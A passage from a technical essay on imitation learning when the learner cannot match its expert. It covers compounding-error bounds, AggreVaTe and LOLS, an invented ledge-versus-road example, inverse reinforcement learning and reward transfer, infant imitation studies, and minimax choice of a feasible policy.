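| Goldilocks | No | Yes | At most the smaller of uCTe and T²e | Recorded demonstrations plus a simulator, for a loss of order Te |
| Hard | No | No | Order T²e in the worst case | Repeated access to the expert, for a loss of order Te |

Suppose T = 100, e = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 20. The general bound for behaviour cloning is 100, the whole of the task. The Goldilocks bound is 20, and a loss of order Te would be around 1. To reach that lower loss, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE. The trainer runs the learner in a simulator to see where it goes, then corrects the training on the expert's old records, for instance by giving more weight to situations that the learner visits more often than the expert did. This works only if the expert occasionally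 got into minor trouble and showed how to get out.

They speculate that this regime is common in practice, but they don't establish it. Their finding is firmer that plain behaviour cloning did excellently on researchers' existing benchmarks because those benchmarks fall into the easy regime. Success on them is therefore poor evidence that a method works when the learner can't match the expert.

For a realizable expert, even long tasks may be harmless. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) takes up the effect of a task's length, which theorists call its *horizon*. A calculation for a simple case shows how the horizon can drop out. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a class of N deterministic policies. Take any policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction p of episodes. The chance that n complete demonstrations all fail to expose it is at most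 (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−pn). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that agrees with all n demonstrations departs from the expert in at most a fraction ln(N/δ)/n of episodes. If the total cost of an episode can vary by at most R, then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + R ln(N/δ)/n.

This bound doesn't depend on T. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of episodes, whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can add up to 1 to the loss, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T². This doesn't contradict the older bound, which holds e fixed. When the expert is realizable, more demonstrations reduce e, and demonstrations of a longer task also contain more steps to learn from. But the policy class may have to grow with the task, for example if the learner needs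 a separate rule for each step.

Under misspecification, the learner's class may contain no policy that agrees with all the demonstrations, and the argument doesn't apply without one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in this case next-token prediction has C_apx = Ω(H), where C_apx is the factor by which the learner's distance from the expert can exceed the irreducible error, the smallest distance possible within its class. In the worst case, then, this factor grows at least in proportion to H, the number of tokens in the sequence. They think changing the training objective may help somewhat, but see little hope of an efficient algorithm that does substantially better.

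A model can score better word by word and still get far more documents wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that one document in a hundred is in Welsh and every document has 100 words. Model A writes flawless English but cannot write Welsh at all. Model B writes both languages and gets each word wrong 0.9% of the time. A gets 1% of words wrong overall, so B has the better per-word score, and its lead would be larger under logarithmic scoring because A rules Welsh out. But A could produce 99% of the documents without a mistake, and B only about 40%, so B spoils about 60 times as many documents.

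Rohatgi and colleagues' result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular language model does this badly. They leave open whether a learner could avoid the barrier by consulting the expert. They also doubt whether the standard additive definition of misspecification is meaningful for pre-training language models.

### The ledge and the safe road

These bounds measure how far the learner falls short of the expert. A separate question is how to value a single step when the learner will later make mistakes that the expert wouldn't. One can value the step by assuming that the expert will take the remaining steps or that the learner will, and the best action can depend on which one assumes.

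Suppose a walker can reach a goal by a ledge or a road. The ledge takes 10 steps and earns 100 points, but a fall earns 0. The road is safe and earns 60. An expert survives each step on the ledge with probability 0.99, and the learner with probability 0.90.

| Route | Who takes the steps | Expected points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ledge | The expert takes all ten | 90 |
| Ledge | The learner takes one, then the expert takes nine | 82 |
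| Ledge | The learner takes all ten | 35 |
| Safe road | Either | 60 |

The expert should take the ledge, but the learner should take the road. A learner that copies the expert takes the ledge and gets 35. A trainer who values the learner's first step as if the expert took over afterward estimates 82 for the ledge, and so also sends the learner there. That estimate allows for the learner's clumsiness only on the first step, while most of the danger lies in the nine steps that follow.

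The figure of 82 is correct if the expert will take over, as a driving instructor with a second set of pedals might, and is wrong only if the learner continues alone. Moral philosophers discuss a similar choice using the case of Professor Procrastinate, who would do best to accept a task and finish it, but would not finish it.

DAgger does not solve this problem, because it would query the expert at the fork and the expert would say to take the ledge. Its guarantee doesn't help either, because nobody recovers from a fall, which makes u large.

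The right choice depends on the length of the ledge as well as on skill. With these rewards, the expert should take any ledge of up to 50 steps, but the learner should take one only if it has four steps or fewer. A learner that has survived the first six steps should therefore keep going, even if it gets a chance to switch to the safe road.

The learner's skill can also change. The ten-step ledge becomes the better route once the learner's chance of surviving each step exceeds 0.950, the tenth root of 0.6. A learner that always takes the road may never reach that level, because it never practises on the ledge. Suppose 50 practice trips would raise its chance from 0.90 to 0.97. Each trip would average at most 25 points less than the road, for a total loss of up to about 1,250 points. At 0.97 the ledge is worth 74 points, 14 more than the road, so the learner would recover the loss within about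 92 later trips. Valuing each step by the learner's present follow-through identifies the better route for today's trip but leaves out what the learner might gain from practice. If falling in a simulator does no harm, there is little reason not to practise there.

### Two values for the same step

Cliff walking, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, involves the same choice without an expert. An agent crosses a grid from one corner to another, with a cliff along the edge between them. It loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. While learning, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10% to keep exploring.

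The algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa both value a step by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of what comes next, but they use different estimates. Q-learning uses max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action in the next situation s′. Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes there, which is sometimes random.

Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off because of its random moves. Each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of being a random move over it, so the agent has a 22% chance of falling over ten such steps. Sarsa finds a longer path, away from the edge. Its total settles at roughly −25 points per crossing, compared with roughly −50 for Q-learning.

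Q-learning still finds the better path for an agent that stops making random moves. If the trainer gradually reduces the random moves to zero, both algorithms learn the shortest path, just as the ledge becomes the better route for a learner who gets steady enough. The mistake is to choose a path as if the agent made no random moves when it still does.

### Whose cost to count in imitation

Imitation learning has its own versions of both valuations. Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced AggreVaTe in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. It values an action by the expert's follow-through. The learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action. The expert then takes over until the end, and the trainer records the cost from that action onward. Over many rounds, the learner trains to choose actions after which the expert does well.

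AggreVaTe corrects a weakness of DAgger, which treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell imagine a car learning to drive near a cliff. If the car drives straight off, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A method that only counts disagreements could therefore learn to drive off the cliff. AggreVaTe avoids this because it records how badly even the expert does after the car goes over the edge. However, each such measurement can take a whole run of the task, whereas DAgger gets one piece of advice from every step.

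But AggreVaTe fails on the ledge, and Ross and Bagnell give nearly the same example. A driver can take a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides or a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road quickly. None of the learner's available policies can stay on it, but some can drive the safe road. AggreVaTe trains the learner to take the narrow road because the expert would do better there, and the learner eventually falls.

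In the walker example, the learner takes the ledge and ends up about 55 points behind the expert. AggreVaTe counts no error at the fork, because the ledge is worth 90 to an expert and the road only 60. It counts the whole loss later, as slips on the ledge that no policy in the class could avoid, and doesn't attribute them to the choice to take the ledge. AggreVaTe's guarantee still holds, but its error term is so large that the guarantee is very weak.

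Ross and Bagnell also describe a method that reverses the roles by starting the learner in situations drawn from another source, such as the expert's own runs, having it try an action, and then letting it continue on its own. They recommend this method when no policy in the class is as good as the expert. If the starting situations match those that the best feasible policy would visit, the method finds a policy at least as good in the long run. But an expert who always takes the ledge provides no starting situations along the safe road, and Ross and Bagnell say that no known method can guarantee the right starting situations.

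Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues mix the two kinds of follow-through in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (2015). Their algorithm, LOLS, lets the learner act up to some point and then tries every available action there. After each action, the expert finishes the task with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. They developed it for tasks such as labelling the words in a sentence, where the "expert" is a reference policy that may be poor.

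They prove that relying on the reference policy's follow-through can mislead the learner in this setting too. In their example, if the reference policy finishes the task, one action leads to a loss of 1 and another to a loss very slightly above 1. The learner therefore picks the first action, although the second would be far better if the learner finished the task itself. Here the reference policy's follow-through is worse than the learner's, whereas on the ledge the expert's is better, but the ranking of the first steps can be wrong in either case.

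Chang and colleagues' guarantee covers a combination of how the learner compares with the reference policy and how it compares with versions of itself that change one decision. A policy is *locally optimal* if changing any single decision would not improve it. Under LOLS, the first step onto the ledge would be worth 35 + 47β points. The safe road is worth 60, so the learner chooses it if β is below about 0.53. An even mixture therefore gives the right answer, but narrowly, with the ledge at about 59 points. A mixture does not guarantee the right answer. If the expert never slipped, an even mixture would put the ledge at about 62 points, and the learner would again take it.

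Chang and colleagues advise against setting β to zero, which would use only the learner's follow-through, because this turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder. Suppose a beginner survives each step with probability 0.5 and has to choose between two ledges, one leading to 100 points and the other to none. The beginner reaches the end of a ledge about once in 1,000 attempts, so almost every trial scores 0 and the two ledges look the same. If an expert takes over after the first step, a few trials are enough to tell them apart. The expert's follow-through helps show where a path leads, even when it exaggerates the learner's chance of getting there.

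*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) proposes using the two in turn when training language models. Its variant of LOLS drops the mixing probability and instead trains with a version of AggreVaTe for a set number of rounds, then switches to PPO++, a reinforcement learning method that scores what the learner produces. The walker would first learn from the expert which ledges lead somewhere, then learn from its own falls which of them to attempt. The switch has to come late enough for the learner to succeed sometimes, but leave enough rounds for it to discover that the safe road is better.

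## Inferring the expert's goal and pursuing it by other means

The walker on the ledge could compare routes because someone had assigned points to them, but demonstrations rarely include points. A record of an expert crossing the ledge doesn't show how bad a fall would have been or what lay at the end of the road. To choose its own route, a learner must first infer the expert's goal.

Children of about 18 months can infer an adult's goal and help achieve it without seeing a successful attempt. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian describes an adult who reaches for a clothes peg and can't get it. The children work out what the adult wants, pick up the peg and hand it over.

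### From behaviour to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decision-making. It consists of situations, actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities of each next situation given the current situation and action. An agent's strength and steadiness are part of its dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding rewards that would make the expert's policy π_E the best available, given that policy and everything in the model except the reward function.

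If the reward depends only on the situation, a candidate passes when, for every situation s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π_E(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here P is the expert's dynamics, and V(s′) is the discounted reward the expert would collect from s′ onward by following its own policy. The expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

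Because P and V both belong to the expert, the inference needs a model of what the expert can do. On the ten-step ledge, suppose the observer knows that the road is worth 60 points but not what the prize on the ledge is worth. If the expert survives each step with probability 0.99 and takes the ledge, the prize must be worth at least 66 points. But an observer who assumed that the expert slips on one step in ten, as the learner does, would conclude that the prize is worth at least 172. A prize that large would justify the ledge for the learner too, so a learner that made this assumption would copy the expert.

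Even with the right dynamics, many rewards can explain the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue and suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the true one.

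### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use demonstrations without identifying the true reward. Their motivating example was driving. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify how much weight a good driver gives to speed, lane and distance from other cars.

They describe each situation by k *features*, numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features, w lists the unknown weights, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

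μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are, and if μ(π) is within a distance ε of the expert's μ_E, the learner's total reward is within ε of the expert's under every permitted w. So the learner only has to match μ_E, which it does in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
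2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

At the end, a person can try out the policies in the collection and pick one. Alternatively, a program can find the mixture of these policies that comes closest to μ_E, and the learner draws one policy from that mixture at the start of each run.

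Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). With probability at least 1 − δ the result is within ε of the expert, provided the number of demonstrations is at least

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

For 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total), this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. In practice, far fewer can be enough. In a highway simulator with 15 features, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and they reported that the learner reproduced every style. For the style of hitting as many cars as possible, the loop gave collisions a positive weight, and the learned driver averaged 0.133 on the collision feature, compared with the demonstrator's 0.117.

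The method improves on copying actions by copying totals and leaving the means open, but it still assumes that the learner can match the expert. The published proof assumes that the estimate of μ_E is among the feature expectations the learner can reach by mixing its policies, and mentions a longer version that allows for a small sampling error. If μ_E lies further outside that set, the margin in step 2 can never fall below the distance between μ_E and the set, so the loop never stops if ε is smaller than that distance.

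### The star the learner cannot collect

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares this method with a proposal of his own. He treats the weights from step 2 as a judge whose task is to tell the human from the learner, and considers what happens when the learner can't fool it. His example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot learn to. The judge may learn to classify any player that collects a star as human. A learner trained to satisfy this judge may score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

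The severity of this problem depends on how hard the star is to reach. If none of the learner's policies ever collects one, a reward for stars alone gives every policy zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The closest mixture would still match the human's points, because the shortfall in stars is the same for every policy.

The harm is more definite when the learner can collect a few stars only by giving up many points. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, the human averages 0.8 for points and 0.8 for stars. The learner can play for points, which gets it 0.8 and 0, or chase stars, which gets it 0 and 0.2. If the loop starts with the policy that plays for points, the learner differs from the human only in stars. Step 2 therefore puts all the weight on stars, and step 4 produces a player that earns no points. The mixture of the two policies that comes closest to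 the human's averages chases stars in 24% of games. That cuts the learner's average for points from 0.80 to 0.61 and raises its average for stars from 0 to 0.05. If the human cared only about points, the learner has lost almost a quarter of its score.

A person could solve the learner's problem by looking through the collection and picking the policy that plays for points. But they would need to know already that points matter more than stars, which is the kind of thing the method was meant to find out.

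Christiano proposes that the human change the demonstration. The human looks at the judge's rule, stops collecting stars, and plays as well as possible without letting the judge recognise them. The judge then trains again. Christiano expects this to be much harder when the human and the learner move through the game differently from start to finish.

### Maximum entropy and adversarial imitation

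Many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations, so matching the expert's does not fully determine the learner's behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the highest-entropy probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's average feature counts. This distribution adds no preference among paths beyond what the matching requires. When each action has only one possible outcome, a path with feature counts f has probability proportional to e^(θ·f), where θ is the list of reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7.

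This also allows for an expert who sometimes takes a worse path, as real drivers do. Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips, mostly for being too short, too circular or too noisy, then fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other four-fifths. In those tests, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

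Matching was possible there because the model planned over the same roads as the drivers. Maximum entropy still requires matching and only determines the choice among behaviours that match. Training adjusts θ in proportion to the difference between the expert's average counts and the learner's, and settles when the difference is zero. In the star example the difference never reaches zero, so plain gradient training raises both weights without limit, while the learner's behaviour approaches the same mixture as before, chasing stars in 24% of games.

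Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed the hand-picked features. Their method compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. A neural network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's situations and actions from the expert's, while the learner trains to make them harder to distinguish. The method minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, with a bonus for entropy, and Ho and Ermon point out that it can imitate an expert exactly.

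A learner that cannot reach the expert cannot match it exactly, and the block-stacking robot had the lowest value of this same divergence when it dropped every pile. A discriminator that can respond to any visible difference can also find many more "stars" than a short list of features would contain, and the length of the learner's arm might be one. If the learner never overlaps with the expert, the divergence stays at its maximum whatever the learner does, so it offers no guidance.

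Some later methods match pairs of successive situations instead of actions, so the learner can use different movements. But *Learning from Observation* notes that this still assumes the learner can get from one situation to the next as the expert did. Matching how often the expert visits each situation is a weaker requirement, though it no longer ensures that the learner behaves similarly.

### Why the ambiguity matters more for this learner

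The learner can infer the expert's goal without having to match the expert. It first fits the reward using the expert's dynamics, under which the expert's behaviour is possible by definition, and then looks for the policy that earns the most of that reward under its own dynamics. In the star game, it would first try to explain the human's play using the human's abilities, and then look for the best policy its own abilities allow.

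But this gives up a protection that matching the expert provides. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee doesn't depend on finding the true reward, because a learner that matches the expert does as well as the expert under every candidate reward. A learner that can't match the expert has to act on one candidate, in situations where the candidates disagree and where the expert may never have been.

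Suppose an expert jumps across a gap and lands on a platform. A reward for standing on the platform would explain this, and so would a reward for jumping at the edge. Because the expert lands every time, we can't tell from its behaviour which reward it is pursuing. A learner too weak to clear the gap will jump into it if it pursues the reward for jumping.

This is an instance of *potential shaping*. For any function Φ that gives each situation a number, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, because the additions cancel along any path except for a constant that depends on the starting point. A reward that depends only on the situation and the action must replace Φ(s′) with its average under the expert's dynamics. If the learner's actions lead to different situations than the expert's would, the additions no longer cancel.

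Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose an expert walking along a ledge falls on one step in a hundred. A penalty of 100 for each fall and a penalty of 1 for each step on the ledge both average 1 a step for the expert, so a learner cannot tell which is right, however much of the expert's behaviour it observes. For a learner that falls on one step in ten, the first penalty averages 10 a step and the second still averages 1. If the learner wrongly settled on the second, it would underestimate the danger tenfold.

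*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version. If a method can't distinguish rewards that differ only in how they spread a step's average reward over its possible outcomes, then after any change of dynamics, the best policies under the inferred reward may not be best under the true one. The same can happen when a method can't detect potential shaping and the learner discounts the future differently from the expert.

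### When an inferred reward transfers

These proofs rule out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, so researchers have looked for restrictions and for better data. Fu and colleagues (2018), who developed a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, sought what they called *disentangled* rewards. In the definition given by *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward is disentangled over a set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every member of the set. One approach is to make the reward depend only on the situation. Such a reward can assign value to being on the platform but not to jumping. However, it can't represent a goal that concerns the actions themselves, such as saving effort.

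*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks, in which either the agent's body or its surroundings change after the reward has been learned. In one task, two of a four-legged robot's legs are disabled. The inferred reward helped the robot learn to move again without new demonstrations, as one would want if the reward captured the expert's goal rather than just its movements. Viano and colleagues (2021) studied maximum-entropy methods when the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's. They bounded the learner's loss in terms of the size of that difference and proposed a more cautious version of the training.

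The other approach is to watch the expert pursue the same goal under different dynamics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if the expert randomizes actions as the maximum-entropy model assumes, demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

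Two environments can pass earlier work's formal test for being "sufficiently different", which assumes perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, and still make it hard to tell the true reward from its opposite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two situations, one rewarded and one not. In the first environment the expert's actions have no effect on what comes next, and in the second they have a slight effect in one situation. This pair passes the test, yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter a good deal, a learner that pursues the opposite reward falls short by about 4.8, on a scale where collecting the reward at every step would be worth 10.

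They replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle, θ, that measures how differently two sets of dynamics constrain the reward. The bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so it is about 90 times larger at 6 degrees than at 60. In a grid world where a wind pushed one expert north and the other east, the inferred reward carried over better to a south wind when the winds were stronger, as the theory predicts. They also show that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers to dynamics close to that expert's, so one set of demonstrations may be enough for a learner that is only slightly weaker than its expert.

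When the learner's dynamics differ more from the expert's, the evidence is discouraging for inferring the goal from one expert but encouraging for inferring it from several. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated small random problems with 20 situations and five actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations. They then measured each method's worst shortfall across 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. Some collections of training dynamics were even, meaning that every pair differed by about the same amount. Others were uneven, with some near-duplicates and some dynamics unlike the rest.

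| Method | Dynamics shown | Shortfall, even collection | Shortfall, uneven collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferred reward | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| One policy imitated from varied experts | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inferred reward | Several, in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred reward | Several, chosen for information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

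A reward inferred under one set of dynamics did worse than copying the expert, even though its learner could work out a new policy for each test and the copier could not. Varied demonstrations account for most of the improvement in the even collections, where a single imitated policy also did well. Inferring a goal helps most clearly in the last row, where the method picks the dynamics in which to watch the expert next. In a separate maze test, the method often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that it values no other part of the maze.

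These problems are tiny and have simple rewards, and the expert acts optimally under whatever dynamics the method chooses, apart from a known amount of randomness. Villin and colleagues suggest that a robotics laboratory could vary the weight or friction of the objects a human operator handles, which costs little compared with the operator's time. It's less clear how to vary an expert's eyesight or knowledge.

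### What the expert could not do

The limits discussed so far are the learner's. Experts have limits too, and some of what they do, such as walking with a limp, reflects those limits rather than their goal. A learner should not copy that behavior.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether infants make this distinction. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. For one group, the adult's hands were occupied holding a blanket around herself; for the other, they lay free on the table. Most infants who had seen her hands free later used their own heads to press the light, while most who had seen her hands occupied used their hands. The researchers proposed that the infants inferred the adult must have had a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were occupied.

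A small calculation shows why that would be sensible. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that using the head is part of the adult's goal. Suppose also that an adult who only wants the light on would use her head 5% of the time if her hands were free. Seeing her use her head with free hands raises the probability that it's part of the goal to 95%. With occupied hands she would use her head either way, so the probability stays at 50%.

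Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed instead that the infants copied what they could and inferred nothing about the adult's reasons. They argued that an infant needs its hands on the table for support when leaning forward, so only the adult with free hands showed a movement that the infant's own body could reproduce. The original comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the position of the adult's hands changes both the adult's options and the movement itself.

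Older children often copy more than the goal requires. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, with some useless steps included. When the box was transparent, so that those steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them and the children tended to repeat them. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. It can make sense because a child often can't tell which steps matter, and many human skills contain steps whose purpose even the expert couldn't explain. Copying a useless step usually does little harm, while leaving out a necessary one can ruin the result. The case for copying is weaker when the learner does the extra step badly.

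An expert's judgement can also be limited. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that infers preferences while allowing the person to have false beliefs or to give in to temptation. In one example, a person heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in, even though another branch of the shop was nearer to where they started. Someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearer branch, so this behaviour better fits someone who wanted the café and failed to foresee the temptation. A person who did foresee it might take a longer route to avoid the shop, which would look inefficient to an observer who assumed perfect self-control.

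A learner with steadier habits could then take the short route and reach the café, but only if it is right about the person's weakness. An observer who assumes enough errors can explain any behaviour by any goal. The person may love doughnuts, or may hate them and plan terribly. Choosing between such explanations requires evidence beyond the one walk, such as what the same person does when the doughnut shop is closed.

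## Searching for the best policy the learner can carry out

A learner that can't tell which of several goals the expert was pursuing can hedge, by looking for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues base their definition of the best feasible policy on this idea. Let R be the set of rewards the expert might have been pursuing, and let J(π, r) now stand for the total reward, rather than the total cost, that policy π can expect under reward r. The best feasible policy is

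π* = argmin_{π ∈ Π} max_{r ∈ R} [J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)].

For each policy in the learner's class Π, the maximum is attained at the reward under which that policy falls furthest behind the expert. The minimum is attained at the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is like a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward that maximizes the learner's shortfall.

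### What the hedge buys and costs

Suppose a delivery robot watches an expert courier who is both fast and gentle with parcels, and the robot can't tell whether the goal was speed or care. It can rush, keep a steady pace or move slowly.

| Policy | Score if speed is the goal | Score if care is the goal | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert courier | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot rushes | 9 | 2 | 8 |
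| Robot keeps a steady pace | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Robot creeps | 2 | 9 | 8 |

The worst-case rule picks the steady pace. Tossing a coin between rushing and creeping would average only 5.5 on each goal. At the steady pace, the robot is at most 4 points behind the courier whichever goal is real. If only speed matters, it scores 3 points less than the 9 it would have scored by rushing. The rule ignores how likely each goal is. A robot that was more than 57% sure that only speed mattered would score higher on average by rushing.

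The guarantee covers only the rewards in R, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that the true reward is one of them. A larger R is more likely to contain the true reward, but including a reward that the learner can't earn can make the rule rate bad policies as highly as good ones. In Christiano's block-stacking example, suppose R contains one reward for any standing pile and another for a pile that goes up fast. The human averages 0.95 on both. The robot can't stack fast, so it is always 0.95 behind on fast piles, and it is never more than 0.95 behind on standing piles. The rule therefore rates a robot that always drops the blocks as highly as one that never does.

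The result is worse in the video game with the stars. If R contains a reward for points and a reward for stars, a learner following the worst-case rule chases stars in 80% of games, which cuts its average for points from 0.80 to 0.16. With apprenticeship learning, it chases stars in only 24% of games.

One could instead measure each shortfall from the best score the learner could achieve under that reward. The block-stacking robot would then complete every pile, and the game player would chase stars in 20% of games. But the demonstrations would matter only for deciding which rewards go into R. In the original formula, they also affect how much each reward matters, because a reward on which the expert scores poorly has little influence on the learner. With either formula, the choice of R determines much of what the learner will do.

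Goel and colleagues use a standard that needs no list of rewards. When they extend their work on stopping to experts outside the learner's class, they define the best policy as the one with the lowest chance of ever departing from the expert's actions during a run, using the training or test conditions, whichever gives the higher chance. By this standard, a run counts as a failure even if the learner reaches the expert's goal by a different route.

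### Few demonstrations, but too much computation

How hard is it to find a good feasible policy? Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show first that it needn't take many demonstrations. Their method STILE, short for Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning, assumes a finite policy class and known dynamics, so that it can calculate any policy's occupancy measure (how often it visits each situation and takes each action there). It then works as follows:

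1. For every pair of policies, find the test that best separates them. A test gives each situation and action a score between −1 and 1.
2. Compare every policy's average on every test with the expert's average in the demonstrations, and note the policy's largest difference.
3. Choose the policy whose largest difference is smallest.

With N recorded expert actions, the chosen policy's shortfall in total reward is, with high probability, at most

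(3/(1 − γ)) · min_{π ∈ Π} ‖d^π − d^{π_E}‖₁ + a term of order (1/(1 − γ)) · √(ln(|Π|/δ)/N),

where d^π is the occupancy measure of policy π, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the length of the task. More demonstrations shrink only the second term. The first depends on how close the class comes to the expert, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square.

Going from a thousand policies to a million roughly doubles the number of demonstrations STILE needs. But the number of pairs to compare rises from about 500,000 to about 500 billion, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies. So although STILE proves that the demonstrations contain enough information, it is impractical to run at scale. Because its tests can score anything, it also treats every bounded reward as a candidate, which has the drawbacks just described.

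A learner that doesn't know the dynamics has to experiment, and it may need an enormous number of trials. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take their lower bound from Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), who study, in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, learners that aim for the best policy in their class without assuming that the class contains the best policy overall. For a task of T steps with two actions at each, and any number C up to 2^T, there is a class of C policies for which a learner must ask the expert or a simulator on the order of C questions to get within ¼ of the best one. This holds even though the learner knows the true reward and the expert will tell it, for any situation and action, how much the expert would go on to score.

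An invented example shows how such a helpful expert can be of little use. A corridor forks 20 times and leads to about a million rooms. Each room has a red button and a green button, one of which earns a point, and the expert always knows which. The learner can reach any room but can press only red buttons, and red earns the point in only one room. At every fork, the expert truthfully reports that a point can be earned down either branch. The learner gets useful information only by asking about the red button in a particular room, and it may have to ask about a million rooms. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes more generally that access to an expert outside the class can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

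Real tasks are rarely this difficult. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reports that when an expert's recorded actions sometimes come from a different policy, methods that learn a policy from the records alone can need exponentially many of them. An algorithm called NAIL avoids this by also querying the expert.

A learner's limits can also make the search easier. Jia and colleagues define a policy class's *spanning capacity* as the largest number of situation-and-action pairs its policies can reach at any one step in any deterministic environment. They prove that, with a simulator, this number largely determines how many trials a learner needs. If the learner in the corridor could turn left only once, it could reach only 21 rooms and check them all.

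### A measure of the learner's flexibility

Since no method works efficiently for every policy class, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues look for a condition under which one does. Theirs, a version of *policy completeness*, asks how much of the possible improvement on a policy the learner is able to make. It uses the *advantage* A(s, a), which is how much better it is to take action a in situation s than to do what the current policy does there, if the current policy takes all the later steps. The completeness error for a policy π and a reward r is

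E_{s∼ρ_E}[max_a A(s, a)] − max_{π′ ∈ Π} E_{s∼ρ_E, a∼π′}[A(s, a)],

where ρ_E is the distribution of situations the expert visits. In the left-hand term, a chooser with no limits picks the best action separately in every situation. In the right-hand term, the learner has to use one of its own policies.

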